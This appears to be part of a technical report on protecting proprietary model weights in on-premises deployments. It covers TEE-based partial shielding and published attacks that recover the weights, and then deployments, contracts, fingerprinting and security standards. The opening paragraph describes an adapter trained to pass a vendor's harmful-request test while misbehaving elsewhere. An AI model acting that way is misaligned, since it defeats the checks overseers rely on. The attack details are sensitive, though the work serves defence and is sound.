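Attestation won't reveal the problem if it measures only the vendor's image, because the adapter is loaded later. The vendor can build a test into the image that sends harmful requests to each newly trained model and blocks any adapter that fails. Someone could train an adapter to pass the test and misbehave elsewhere, so the vendor should also run its filters as separate programs that the adapter can't change. For a model with dangerous capabilities, it is safer to forbid fine-tuning and let the customer supply its documents in the prompt instead.

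## Protecting weights when the accelerator is not trusted

Some customers want to run a protected model on a machine whose GPU has no confidential mode. Mature support for this mode is still largely limited to recent NVIDIA server hardware, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). A vendor may also distrust the mode, since NVIDIA publishes few details of how it works. In either case, the vendor has to assume that the customer can read anything in the GPU's memory.

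Partial shielding is an attempt to protect weights on a GPU that the vendor does not trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU keeps a small secret and gives the GPU disguised weights. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic with them, and the TEE corrects the results. The vendor still has to trust the TEE, which a customer with a memory interposer can attack.

### Disguising one layer

Suppose a layer has four weights, W, and receives the input x:

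```
x = [3  1]      W = [2  1]      x·W = [10  6]
                    [4  3]
```

The TEE multiplies the first column of W by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps the columns. The GPU receives this disguised matrix and multiplies x by it:

```
W' = [ 5  4]      x·W' = [30  20]
     [15  8]
```

The TEE swaps the two results back and divides them by 2 and 5, which gives the correct answer, [10 6]. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the GPU does 268 million multiplications per token, while the TEE does 16,384 divisions.

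A stronger disguise would add a random number to every weight. The GPU would then compute x·(W + R), and the TEE would have to subtract x·R. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that computing x·R takes as much work as computing x·W, so the TEE could compute x·W itself with no extra work. The disguise therefore has to be simple enough for the TEE to undo with little computation, and most of the attacks on partial shielding exploit that simplicity.

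### From Slalom to Amulet

Slalom, which Liu and colleagues credit with pioneering the split between a TEE and an untrusted GPU, hid the user's input but not the weights. The TEE adds a list of random numbers r to the input x, the GPU returns (x + r)·W, and the TEE subtracts r·W, which it has calculated in advance. Because the GPU receives the weights W in readable form, Slalom would not help a vendor protect its model. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Slalom was 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU at running the image classifier ResNet-18.

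TransLinkGuard (2024) hides the weights by shuffling them into a secret order. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains how it works in a Llama model. The data reach each layer shuffled to match the weights, so the two shuffles cancel and the GPU can do most of the layer alone. Before the layer's last multiplication, however, the data are back in their normal order. The TEE adds a random mask, shuffles the data and sends them to the GPU, then subtracts the mask's effect from the result.

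Together, these transfers to the TEE involve a lot of data. If the example model had 100 layers and each sent 16,384 two-byte numbers to the TEE and back, the traffic would be 6.6 MB per token. At 10,000 tokens a second, the CPU would have to process 66 GB every second.

Amulet needs only two exchanges with the TEE for each inference, one at the start and one at the end. It disguises the input as well as the weights, using secret matrices Q₀ and Q₁:

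x' = x·Q₀

W' = Q₀⁻¹·W·Q₁

When the GPU multiplies them, Q₀ and its inverse cancel, which leaves x·W·Q₁. With the same x and W as before:

```
Q₀ = [1  1]      Q₁ = [2  1]
     [0  1]           [1  1]

x' = [3  4]      W' = [-6  -4]      x'·W' = [26  16]
                      [11   7]
```

Multiplying [26 16] by the inverse of Q₁ gives [10 6] again. The TEE doesn't have to do this after every layer, because the next layer's weights already include the inverse of Q₁. Amulet also mixes the rows of the input, adds a fresh random mask to it, and uses larger matrices to disguise steps that aren't multiplications.

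Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 graphics card. Running models with Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running them on an unprotected GPU, but was eight to nine times faster than running them entirely in the TEE. The largest model they tested, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion weights. Disguising ResNet-152 tripled its size.

These results are less encouraging for a chatbot. Mao and colleagues used GPT-2 to classify film reviews, which takes one pass through the model, but generating text takes one pass per token. Amulet also needs fresh masks for each inference, and preparing them took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. If every token needed its own set, preparing the masks for a 1,000-token answer would take 12 minutes.

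Mao and colleagues say they have proved that the disguised weights reveal no information about the originals. That claim looks too strong for a language model. By Amulet's own formulas, the same secret matrix N disguises the input and the output of an attention block. If V and O are two of that block's weight matrices, the customer can multiply their disguised versions together and get:

V'·O' = N⁻¹·(V·O)·N

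This product has the same eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) as the undisguised V·O, so the customer learns something about the weights, though the eigenvalues alone don't reveal them.

### How the disguises failed

Swapping and scaling columns leaves their directions unchanged. In the first example, the column (2, 4) became (4, 8), which points the same way. Many companies start from a public model and train it further on private data, which changes the weights only slightly. If the public model has a column (2.1, 3.9), an attacker can guess that (4, 8) is its disguised counterpart. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this attack, ArrowMatch, in 2025.

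They also proposed a defence called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret direction to each column. Liu and colleagues broke it a year later with an attack called ArrowRevelio. Because every column contains some of the secret direction, that direction is the strongest pattern in the matrix. The attack finds and removes it, then matches what is left of each column to the public model. In six tests it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The three classifiers it rebuilt gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. Rebuilding BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, took about 12 seconds.

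ArrowCloak's security argument relies on Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For the argument to work, it must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that it only rewrites ArrowCloak's equation to look like that problem, which does not prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break.

Using more secret directions makes the attack less effective. With 512 of them, the rebuilt BERT-base agreed with the original only 48% of the time on a test with two possible answers, about the same as random guessing. But Liu and colleagues calculate that removing 512 directions takes the TEE as much arithmetic as doing all the protected multiplications itself.

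Zhou and colleagues then attacked several schemes with one method, Collapse. They showed that seven published disguises, including those of TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, all combine four operations: shuffling columns, scaling them, changing a few individual weights, and adding a mask built from a few directions. Some schemes change their masks regularly so that an attacker can't learn them, but this produces differently masked versions of the same weights, and Collapse needs only four of these to separate the mask from the weights. It then uses a public base model to restore the column order and trains the result briefly on a small amount of data.

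| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The public base model | 62.5% |
| Weights disguised by NNSplitter, without recovery | 39.6% |
| Weights recovered from NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| Weights recovered from TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| Weights recovered from ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| The vendor's real weights | 91.1% |

NNSplitter's results show that testing a disguised model only as it stands can be misleading. Another survey titled *SoK*, which covers AI on mobile devices, reports that NNSplitter cut unauthorised users' accuracy to 10% by protecting only 0.002% of the weights. The disguised model was useless as it stood, but it still contained nearly all the original weights, which an attacker could use. Zhou and colleagues tested only the disguises, not each complete system, on models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

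They also proposed a new disguise that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. Against Collapse, it cut the copy's accuracy to 62.2%, no better on average than starting from the public model. But they didn't adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed against, so a vendor should wait until somebody has tried an attack tailored to the new disguise before relying on it.

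The method is also slow. In the prototype, one of BERT-base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds with the new disguise. The GPU accounted for only 4.9 milliseconds, and the rest was spent disguising data, moving it and correcting the results. A faster GPU would therefore save almost no time, though a better-written program would run faster.

Saini and colleagues attacked the random masks instead. The TEE would have to load the whole weight matrix to calculate the effect of a new mask, so systems like TransLinkGuard prepare a few masks in advance and combine them in random proportions. The combinations always stay within a small, fixed set of directions. An attacker who records enough of them can identify those directions and work out the secret shuffle. This took about six minutes for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, so all 32 layers would take about three hours. The attack also worked against models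 with 405 billion weights.

The same flaw defeats a common check on whether the GPU returns correct results. Soter and TSQP, two other partial-shielding systems, mix test inputs with known outputs into the data they send to the GPU. Because they build these inputs from a fixed set, an attacker can recognise them, return the correct outputs for them and tamper with everything else.

### What the attacker has to know

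| Attack | Public base model | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | Needed | Labelled examples, collected by querying the model |
| ArrowRevelio | Needed | None |
| Collapse | Needed | Several disguised versions of the weights, and up to 1% as much data as the original training set |
| Saini and colleagues' attack | Not needed | A record of the data passing between the TEE and the GPU |

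A vendor that has trained its model from scratch and never published it is safer against the first three attacks. But this protection depends on every related model staying secret too, because a leaked earlier version or an open model from the same family might serve as the base model. Collapse removes the masks before it uses the base model, so an attacker without a base model could still recover most of the weights in each column, but not the columns' order or scale.

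The limit on data gives the vendor little protection on a customer's premises, because the model's own answers can serve as labelled examples.

For now, a vendor shouldn't rely on partial shielding to protect a valuable model. Attackers have broken most of the well-known designs, and the remaining defences have had little hostile testing. Working prototypes exist, but none handles a model with close to a trillion weights. Partial shielding might still suit a small model on a laptop or phone, where the weights would otherwise be readable.

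### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, disguises where the weights are stored without changing their values. AI software normally stores weights in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone who copies the GPU's raw memory can easily work out which numbers belong to which layer. CloakLM limits and reshapes the traffic between CPU and GPU, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the GPU's physical memory. The serving software keeps a map so it can still find them.

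Jain and colleagues tested it on LLaMA and Qwen models and report nearly the same speed as without protection.

CloakLM assumes that the vendor controls the server's operating system and drivers. It considers attacks from outside that software, by another tenant's machine, another GPU on the same network, or a person with a probe. A customer who administers the server can read the map or alter the programs that use it, and Jain and colleagues say that no software-only layout defence can stop such an attacker. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

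CloakLM makes more sense on a server the vendor administers in the customer's building. There it could supplement the GPU's confidential mode, because an attacker who got past the access controls would find scattered fragments instead of an orderly model. The fragments would still contain real weights, though, and an attacker with a related public model might be able to match the fragments to that model.

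### Computing without trusting a chip

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A customer could encrypt its prompt and send it to the vendor, which would run the model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted answer. The weights would stay with the vendor, and only the customer could read the prompt and answer. But the encrypted data would have to leave the customer's building, which its rules may forbid.

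The vendor could instead send the customer encrypted weights. The customer's computer would then produce encrypted answers, and the vendor would have to decrypt each one with its key, so this wouldn't work at an air-gapped site.

Multiparty computation divides the work between organisations so that none of them has all the information. Suppose the vendor splits the earlier matrix W into two random-looking shares, A and B, that add up to W:

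```
A = [7  -3]      x·A = [ 22  -4]
    [1   5]

B = [-5   4]     x·B = [-12  10]
    [ 3  -2]
```

The customer computes x·A, another party computes x·B, and the results add up to [10 6]. Neither share alone reveals the weights. In a real model the parties can't add up their results after each layer, because the customer could use many such results to calculate W. They have to keep the results in shares and exchange messages whenever the model does anything other than add or multiply by known numbers. These exchanges happen in every layer for every token, and each party has to store and process a full-sized share.

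Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation both protect the weights mathematically, so opening a server wouldn't expose them. Multiparty computation only works if the parties don't pool their shares. The main obstacle to both methods is speed. Saini and colleagues say that homomorphic encryption is often too slow for language models that have to respond quickly, because each operation on encrypted numbers takes far more computation than the same operation on unencrypted ones.

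Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against that provider.

### Tying the weights to a device

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences unique to each chip, such as which way each memory cell tends to settle when the power comes on. A few cells settle differently each time, so the chip uses error correction to get the same key at every start. The key doesn't exist in the chip while the power is off, so a thief can't read it from storage.

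Chip makers already use PUFs to protect keys. A vendor could encrypt the data key so that only a chip with a particular PUF could decrypt it, which would make the encrypted weights useless on any other machine. But an untrusted GPU on the right machine would still hold readable weights, and the customer could copy them.

The device-bound licences proposed in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* have the same limit, since they also rely on a TEE to guard the weights after decryption. The paper's first author has applied for patents on several parts of the wider design. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme* (2026) uses no trusted hardware and ties recovery of the disguised weights to each user's key. This could stop someone who steals the file without a key, but an authorised customer has a key and controls the computer that uses it.

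### Fixing the weights in silicon

A vendor could build the weights into a chip, as permanent connections or read-only memory, so that the customer would have no weight file to copy and no decryption key to steal. Placing the arithmetic circuits beside the weights would keep the weights off the wiring between chips.

The first difficulty is size. The example model has 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits of weights, and an NVIDIA B200 has about 208 billion transistors. At one transistor per bit, storing the weights alone would take about 38 such chips. A model with eight billion four-bit weights needs only 32 billion bits and could fit on one chip.

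The vendor would also have to give the weights to the chip factory, and it would have to replace the hardware to update the model or fix a weakness in its refusals. It couldn't end access by withholding a decryption key, so it would have to build in a separate lock that required a lease. A customer worried about being cut off might prefer a chip without that lock.

It is also possible to read built-in weights. Enthusiasts have recovered programs from the read-only chips in old arcade games by dissolving the packaging and photographing the circuits. A modern chip has much smaller features in many more layers, so copying a model this way would take expensive equipment and a lot of work. But the customer could take as long as it needed, and the vendor couldn't change the weights after delivery.

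## Current deployments and the agreements around them

Companies that sold on-site access to leading proprietary models in 2026 loaded the weights from files onto ordinary accelerators. Their arrangements differed mainly in who owned the machine, who ran it, and whether it could work without a network.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud software for machines outside Google's data centres. Google sells a connected form, which it manages over a network, and an air-gapped form, which never has to contact Google. In August 2025 the company announced that Gemini was generally available on the air-gapped form and in preview on the connected one. It said the system used Intel TDX on the CPU and NVIDIA's confidential computing on the GPUs, the same combination as the example server. The customer, a partner or Google can operate an air-gapped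 installation.

One partner, the American cloud company Cirrascale, announced in April 2026 that it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud to companies and public bodies, connected or air-gapped (Cirrascale, 2026). Cirrascale chooses the hardware configuration, tunes it for Gemini and provides support. It calls the service on-premises but says the machines are in its own data centres. This makes the weights easier to defend, because the customer's staff can't physically reach the server, but it doesn't help a bank whose rules require data to stay in its own building.

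Cirrascale's offer includes an appliance with eight GPUs. Its sellers claim that the weights stay in memory and that tampering disables the machine. Cirrascale's April announcement doesn't mention either feature or any outside test of them.

An appliance that keeps unencrypted weights only in memory needs the decryption key at every restart. At an air-gapped site, a local device has to hold that key while the power is off. Buyers and Google should care more about how that device is protected than about how the memory is protected.

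Disabling the machine could mean cutting its power, blocking start-up, or erasing a key it needs to start. Erasing the key, as tamper-responding enclosures do, gives more protection than cutting the power. A buyer should ask which of these the machine does, whether its sensors still work when it is unplugged, and how long a repair takes after a false alarm.

### AWS AI Factories

An AWS AI Factory is a section of Amazon's cloud installed in a customer's data centre. AWS supplies the accelerators, network equipment and storage, and the customer provides space and power. AWS says it deploys and manages the infrastructure itself, and that only its own staff are authorised to operate it. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) incorrectly states that customers provide the data-centre hardware.

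An AI Factory serves one customer or a group that the customer chooses, such as several agencies of the same government. The customer may own the building or rent space in one. Installation takes about three to six months once the site is ready. The accelerators can be Amazon's Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs, including the B200 and B300.

Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku became available in customers' data centres on 2 December 2026. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that access to Claude Fable depends on the country. OpenAI's models became available at the same time, also with geographic limits, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos*. AWS says that inference with both companies' models runs entirely within the customer's data centre. Demand is harder to judge. Amazon named three organisations interested in using Claude this way, but Infobae noted that one of them,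 the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, was still weighing the costs and technical feasibility, and that Amazon gave no prices.

An AI Factory is attached to a parent Region, one of the groups of data centres that make up AWS's public cloud. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026) describes a diagram in which Anthropic shows how the work is divided. Together with AWS's documentation, it gives this picture:

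| Runs or stays on the customer's site | Depends on the AWS Region |
|---|---|
| Inference, with its prompts and answers | The management console and the addresses to which programs send commands |
| Automated safety checks on Claude's use | System management and software updates |
| Data that the system retains | Services such as AWS's DynamoDB database |
| Training and fine-tuning, if the customer does any | Storage in the Region, if the customer chooses to use it |

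Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of an AI Factory working without a network connection. A customer should therefore assume the connection is necessary and ask how long the model would keep working if it were lost.

For the vendor, the connection removes several problems of an air-gapped site. AWS can install a security update or a new safety filter without waiting for a courier or the customer's administrator. Most of the processor attacks described earlier also require control of the host's software or firmware, which the customer doesn't have here. But the machine is still in the customer's building, and the customer controls the doors and the power supply. To attach a probe, one of the customer's employees would have to get past whatever locks, sensors and staff AWS had put around the machine.

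Anthropic and OpenAI also have to trust AWS, in addition to the customer. AWS engineers know the system far better than the customer does, so a dishonest one could steal the weights more easily than the customer could.

### What Nitro v7 is said to guarantee

Nitro is the set of cards, chips and software that AWS uses to run its servers. The cards handle storage and networking separately from the main processor. In slides presented at a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) says its hypervisor has no command line and no remote login. It also says no person or system has a mechanism to log in to a host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read the customer's encrypted storage. AWS says engineers repairing a server can use only a small set of recorded commands, none of which can reach customer data.

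Amazon says that Nitro v7, released in December 2026, provides "Zero Operator Access" for Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. Bedrock, the Amazon service through which customers reach the models, reportedly gives the same protection during inference. These promises are mainly about the customer's data. A promise to a bank that neither AWS nor Anthropic can read its prompts is not a promise to Anthropic that the bank can't read the weights.

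Two years earlier, AWS had described goals for AI systems that were closer to the vendor's needs. They included keeping model weights out of the infrastructure operator's reach and letting customers isolate AI data from themselves (AWSInsider, 2024). A company that can load weights onto a server without its own staff being able to read them is in much the same position as a vendor sending weights to an outside party. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, says Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to have Claude installed outside its usual environments. Amazon also says that AWS meets the security requirements Anthropic set, but an outsider would need to see those requirements to judge what this means.

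In the speech that introduced Nitro v7, AWS's chief executive talked mostly about speed. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that the new card carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as the last one. At that rate, the weights of the example model would cross the connection in five seconds:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second = 5 seconds

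A limit on outgoing traffic would therefore have to be in place from the start, because nobody could react in time once a leak began.

Outsiders have checked some of this, but not the arrangement as a whole. In 2023 NCC Group, a security company hired by AWS, reviewed Nitro's design and found no gap that would undermine the claims about operator access. That review predates AI Factories and Nitro v7. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes how AWS has formally verified its hypervisor, using mathematical proof to check that the program behaves as specified. This is stronger than ordinary testing, but AWS did the work itself, and a proof about a program can't rule out someone physically probing the wires. Cornelißen looked for an independent check of the promise of zero operator access in AI Factories and found none.

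AWS says in its conference slides that Nitro's security chip protects against physical attacks. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel decline to promise this for their processors, so a vendor should ask AWS which attacks it means and who has tried them. AWS also describes memory encryption on some servers as an extra defence against attacks on the memory's wiring. TEE.fail recovered keys from encrypted memory, so the vendor would also need details of AWS's encryption.

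A vendor could ask for evidence of what is running. AWS offers remote attestation for its virtual machines through NitroTPM, its version of the security chip that records start-up measurements. But AWS makes the hardware, signs the evidence and operates the machine, so the evidence mainly protects the vendor against mistakes and outsiders, and much less against AWS. Amazon does have a reason to guard Claude's weights, because it was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the stock-market listing, according to Clubic (2026), and would lose money if the model leaked. The same stake makes Amazon and Anthropic poor substitutes for an independent auditor.

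### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, announced that OpenAI would install one of its o-series reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. OpenAI's partner Microsoft would help deploy it. The plan was to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories could use the model too.

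Here the customer owns and runs the machine and can keep OpenAI's ordinary staff out. The announcements described no technical protection for the weights, but OpenAI could rely on the site's armed guards, the security clearances of the people who work there, and the criminal penalties for mishandling classified material. A private company can't offer its supplier comparable protection. OpenAI said its researchers with clearances would advise on safety and that the partners would carefully review proposed uses. This gave OpenAI some view of how the laboratory used the model, which a vendor normally loses at a disconnected site.

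These protections depend on the government honouring the agreement. If the government copied the weights for another agency, OpenAI would have little means of noticing and might not be allowed to discuss it publicly.

### The arrangements compared

This comparison also includes NVIDIA's reference architecture, which is a design for others to build from rather than a service. NVIDIA's listed partners supply key management, servers and software. A tested configuration shows only that these parts work together, so a buyer should ask each partner to name a model vendor that has already shipped valuable weights this way.

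| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | Who operates it | Who holds the keys to the weights | Does it need a network? | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer or a partner | The customer, a partner or Google | Something on the site must hold or release them; the buyer should ask what | No | Researchers have tested the processors' protections and broken some; the seller should show any test of the whole system |
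| Gemini through Cirrascale | Cirrascale or the customer | Cirrascale or the customer, depending on the contract | Not stated in Cirrascale's announcement | Optional | No test cited in the announcement |
| Claude and OpenAI models in AWS AI Factories | AWS | AWS | Not stated in AWS's documentation, which covers keys for the customer's data | Yes, to a parent Region | A 2023 review of an earlier Nitro; Cornelißen found no check of the current claim |
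| OpenAI's model on Venado | The US government | Los Alamos | Not stated in the 2025 announcements | No outside connection on a classified network | Nothing public |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Usually the customer | Usually the customer | The vendor's key service, or a product such as Fortanix's | Yes, unless the site has its own broker | Gu and colleagues examined the H100; TEE.fail defeated the CPU's attestation |

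AWS's arrangement is probably the best one for a vendor whose main worry is the customer, because the customer neither owns nor administers the hardware. It would be the worst one for a customer who mainly fears being cut off. Cornelißen points out that if the terms change or an export ban is imposed, the customer still has the building, but someone else decides what runs there.

A European customer also has to consider US law. The CLOUD Act allows American authorities to demand data that an American company controls, even when the data are abroad. AWS says it has no technical means of reading the workloads in an AI Factory. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic addressed in its announcement whether a court would still treat AWS as controlling those workloads.

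### What a contract adds

A contract can't stop a person with a probe, but it can make attaching the probe unlawful.

A vendor needs a contract clause that forbids the customer from opening the machine, probing it, or extracting data from it, because the law might otherwise allow this. Model weights are usually protected as trade secrets, since it is unclear whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of the same year likewise lets anyone who lawfully possesses a product take it apart and study it, unless a valid duty forbids this. A customer that owns its server could therefore argue that it was free to open the case and study the contents. AWS is in a simpler position with an AI Factory, because the customer doesn't own the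 hardware and would be tampering with somebody else's property.

Such a ban has to allow maintenance. A workable version names the technicians who may open the server, requires advance notice to the vendor, and has the technicians record the old and new seal numbers. It should also let anyone cut the power in a fire.

Technology only partly enforces a licence's limits on where and how a model is used. A licence can specify the building, the registered processors, the groups of employees who may use the model, and forbidden uses such as training a rival model. The list of registered processors enforces the limit on which hardware may run the model. For other terms, such as the building and the ban on training a rival, the vendor has to rely on the customer's promise and whatever records it can inspect.

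Inspection rights make those promises easier to check, but a dishonest customer given ten days' notice could use that time to remove a probe. Since a defence ministry or a hospital won't admit strangers at any hour, the parties could agree on a small group of inspectors whom the customer approves in advance and who may then arrive without notice. AWS already accepts similar terms that bind it rather than the customer. It says it can agree with a customer on rules for the nationality or security clearance of local staff, and on programmes to monitor and audit access to data.

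When the contract ends, the vendor will want everything returned or destroyed. It can easily make every remaining encrypted copy useless by destroying its wrapping key, as long as nobody has obtained the data key. The server is harder to deal with because it may hold a sealed key, a crash file or an unexpired lease, so the vendor should collect the drives or watch somebody wipe them. A signed certificate of destruction can't prove that no other copy exists, though a false certificate would help the vendor in court.

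The contract should require the customer to report incidents promptly, because a theft of keys can look like an ordinary restart. Reportable incidents should include a broken seal, a missing drive, an unexplained loss of power, or an intruder on the host. The contract should also set a short deadline, perhaps 24 hours, and specify what to do with the machine. Switching it off clears the weights from memory but also destroys traces of the intruder's program that investigators might need. If the vendor suspects a theft in progress, losing that evidence is less harmful than losing the weights.

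The two sides disagree most about liability. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, as is common. If the model cost $500 million to develop, the cap covers 2% of that. The vendor will want no cap for a leak. The customer can fairly answer that it isn't at fault for a flaw in an AMD processor or a dishonest technician from the vendor's contractor. A sensible contract would make the customer's liability unlimited for deliberate copying, set a higher cap for carelessness such as missing an update deadline, and impose no liability for attacks the customer could not have prevented. The customer should ask for matching terms in case the vendor's software leaks the customer's prompts or the vendor wrongly stops the model.

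AWS (2025) advertises that customers can use models through it without negotiating a separate contract with each model provider, so Anthropic's terms reach the customer through AWS. If a customer's employee broke into a rack, Anthropic might have to rely on AWS to enforce the contract, unless the contract gave Anthropic the right to enforce it directly. The Weight Custody Manifest, with its two signatures, is one way to record which technical terms every party has accepted, but it doesn't determine who can sue for a breach.

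### Giving each customer a slightly different copy

The vendor can trace a leaked copy to a customer by making small changes to each copy before delivery, in a secret pattern called a fingerprint.

Suppose the vendor picks 10,000 of the example model's trillion weights. For each customer it draws 10,000 random signs, s<sub>i</sub>, each +1 or −1. The vendor moves each chosen weight, w<sub>i</sub>, up or down by one of its 256 levels, according to the sign. The changes affect one weight in 100 million, so they should make no noticeable difference to the answers. When a copy with weights w′<sub>i</sub> turns up on the internet, the vendor calculates a score for every customer:

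score = Σ s<sub>i</sub> · (w′<sub>i</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>)

For the customer whose copy it is, every term is +1 and the score is 10,000. For any other customer, the signs agree about half the time, so the terms nearly cancel and the score is usually within a few hundred of zero.

The pattern survives a good deal of damage, because the vendor adds up so many small pieces of evidence:

| What the thief did to the copy | Score for the source | Typical size of a chance score |
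|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rounded every weight from eight bits to four | About 10,000 | About 470 |
| Averaged the copies of two customers | About 5,000 for each of them | About 70 |

The last case may seem surprising. Two customers who compare their files can see where they differ, which is at about 5,000 of the chosen weights, and erase the pattern there. At the other 5,000 their signs happen to agree, so those weights look the same as the rest of the trillion, and the pattern points to both customers. Larger groups do better. If five customers compare copies, they all agree at only about 625 of the chosen weights:

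10,000 × 2 ÷ 2<sup>5</sup> = 625

They can then alter the other 9,375, perhaps to make the evidence ambiguous. Cryptographers have designed codes to resist such groups, but these codes need more weights as the group grows.

A fingerprint also adds work before delivery, because each customer's file has a different digest and needs its own manifest and its own entry in any policy that checks the weights. This adds little work for a vendor that already encrypts a separate file for each customer.

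The vendor needs the leaked file to find the pattern, so this check can't catch a thief who runs the model privately or sells access to it without publishing the weights. The vendor could also train each copy to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on suspicious services. However, this behaviour is easier to remove, through further training or a filter, than 10,000 scattered changes to the weights. A distilled copy has no fingerprint in its weights because those weights are new.

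Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked, not who leaked it. An intruder, a repair technician or an employee of the cloud company might have taken it from the customer's site. Someone at the vendor, which made the fingerprinted file, might also have leaked the vendor's own copy. An accused customer could reasonably ask whether the vendor chose the signs after seeing the leak. To answer this, the vendor can give a digest of each customer's sign list to an independent party before delivery. It should also delete its own readable copy of the fingerprinted file after encrypting it, and keep records of the deletion.

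### Why damages cannot recall a leaked file

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA models and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them directly with one another. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but these couldn't remove copies on people's own computers.

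A court has the same difficulty. It can order a known person to delete a file or pay for the harm. In extraordinary cases, US trade-secrets law lets a judge order a seizure without first notifying the accused person. These orders can help while one former employee has the weights on one drive, but not once a thousand unidentified people have copies, some of them in countries that won't enforce the orders. Trade-secret protection also depends on secrecy, so once the weights are widely available, the vendor may have no claim against people who later download them in good faith.

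Money compensates the vendor for lost sales, but it doesn't protect people outside the contract who could be harmed if a leaked model helps somebody build a weapon. Governments and research institutes have therefore tried to set standards that a vendor should meet before a leak happens.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers into five groups and defines a security level for each. A system at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by the corresponding group. RAND illustrates each group with a rough size and budget:

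| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states' cyber agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
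| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that no company could reach level 5 at the time and that getting there would require help from governments.

Level 3 is hard to meet on a customer's site. The listening device in TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, under a thousandth of the attacker's budget assumed at that level. A site where one employee could attach such a device unnoticed would fall short of level 3, however good its software was. In 2026 RAND published a more detailed list of 262 controls for level 3, but the vendor has to decide which of them a customer must carry out.

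On-site sales also conflict with one of RAND's main recommendations, which is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Every customer site adds a copy and more people who might be able to reach it. Encryption and TEEs reduce the risk from the added copy, but a vendor of a very capable model should still treat each site as an exception it has to justify. The vendor could keep its most capable model in its own data centres and send customers an older or smaller one.

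### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

A company that signs has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least outsiders without state backing and its own insiders. The code then lists measures for protecting weights that nobody has published. They include:

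- a register of every device and place where the weights are stored
- encryption in storage and in transit, with readable weights only in temporary memory
- confidential computing with attested hardware while the weights are in use
- physical access only for people who need it, with regular inspections
- outside security reviews

A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aim. The duty lasts until the company has published the weights or securely deleted them, so it continues after the weights reach a customer. The vendor remains responsible for a machine it may not own, so it has to get what it needs from the customer by contract. For example, the contract would have to require the customer to report when it moves the server, because otherwise the vendor's register would be wrong.

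The code also requires a company to send the EU's AI Office a first report of a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The contract's clause on incident notice should reflect this deadline. If a customer had ten days to tell the vendor about a broken seal, the vendor might comply only because it hadn't known about the breach sooner. If the customer must report within 24 hours, the vendor has four days left to investigate, counting the five days from the customer's discovery.

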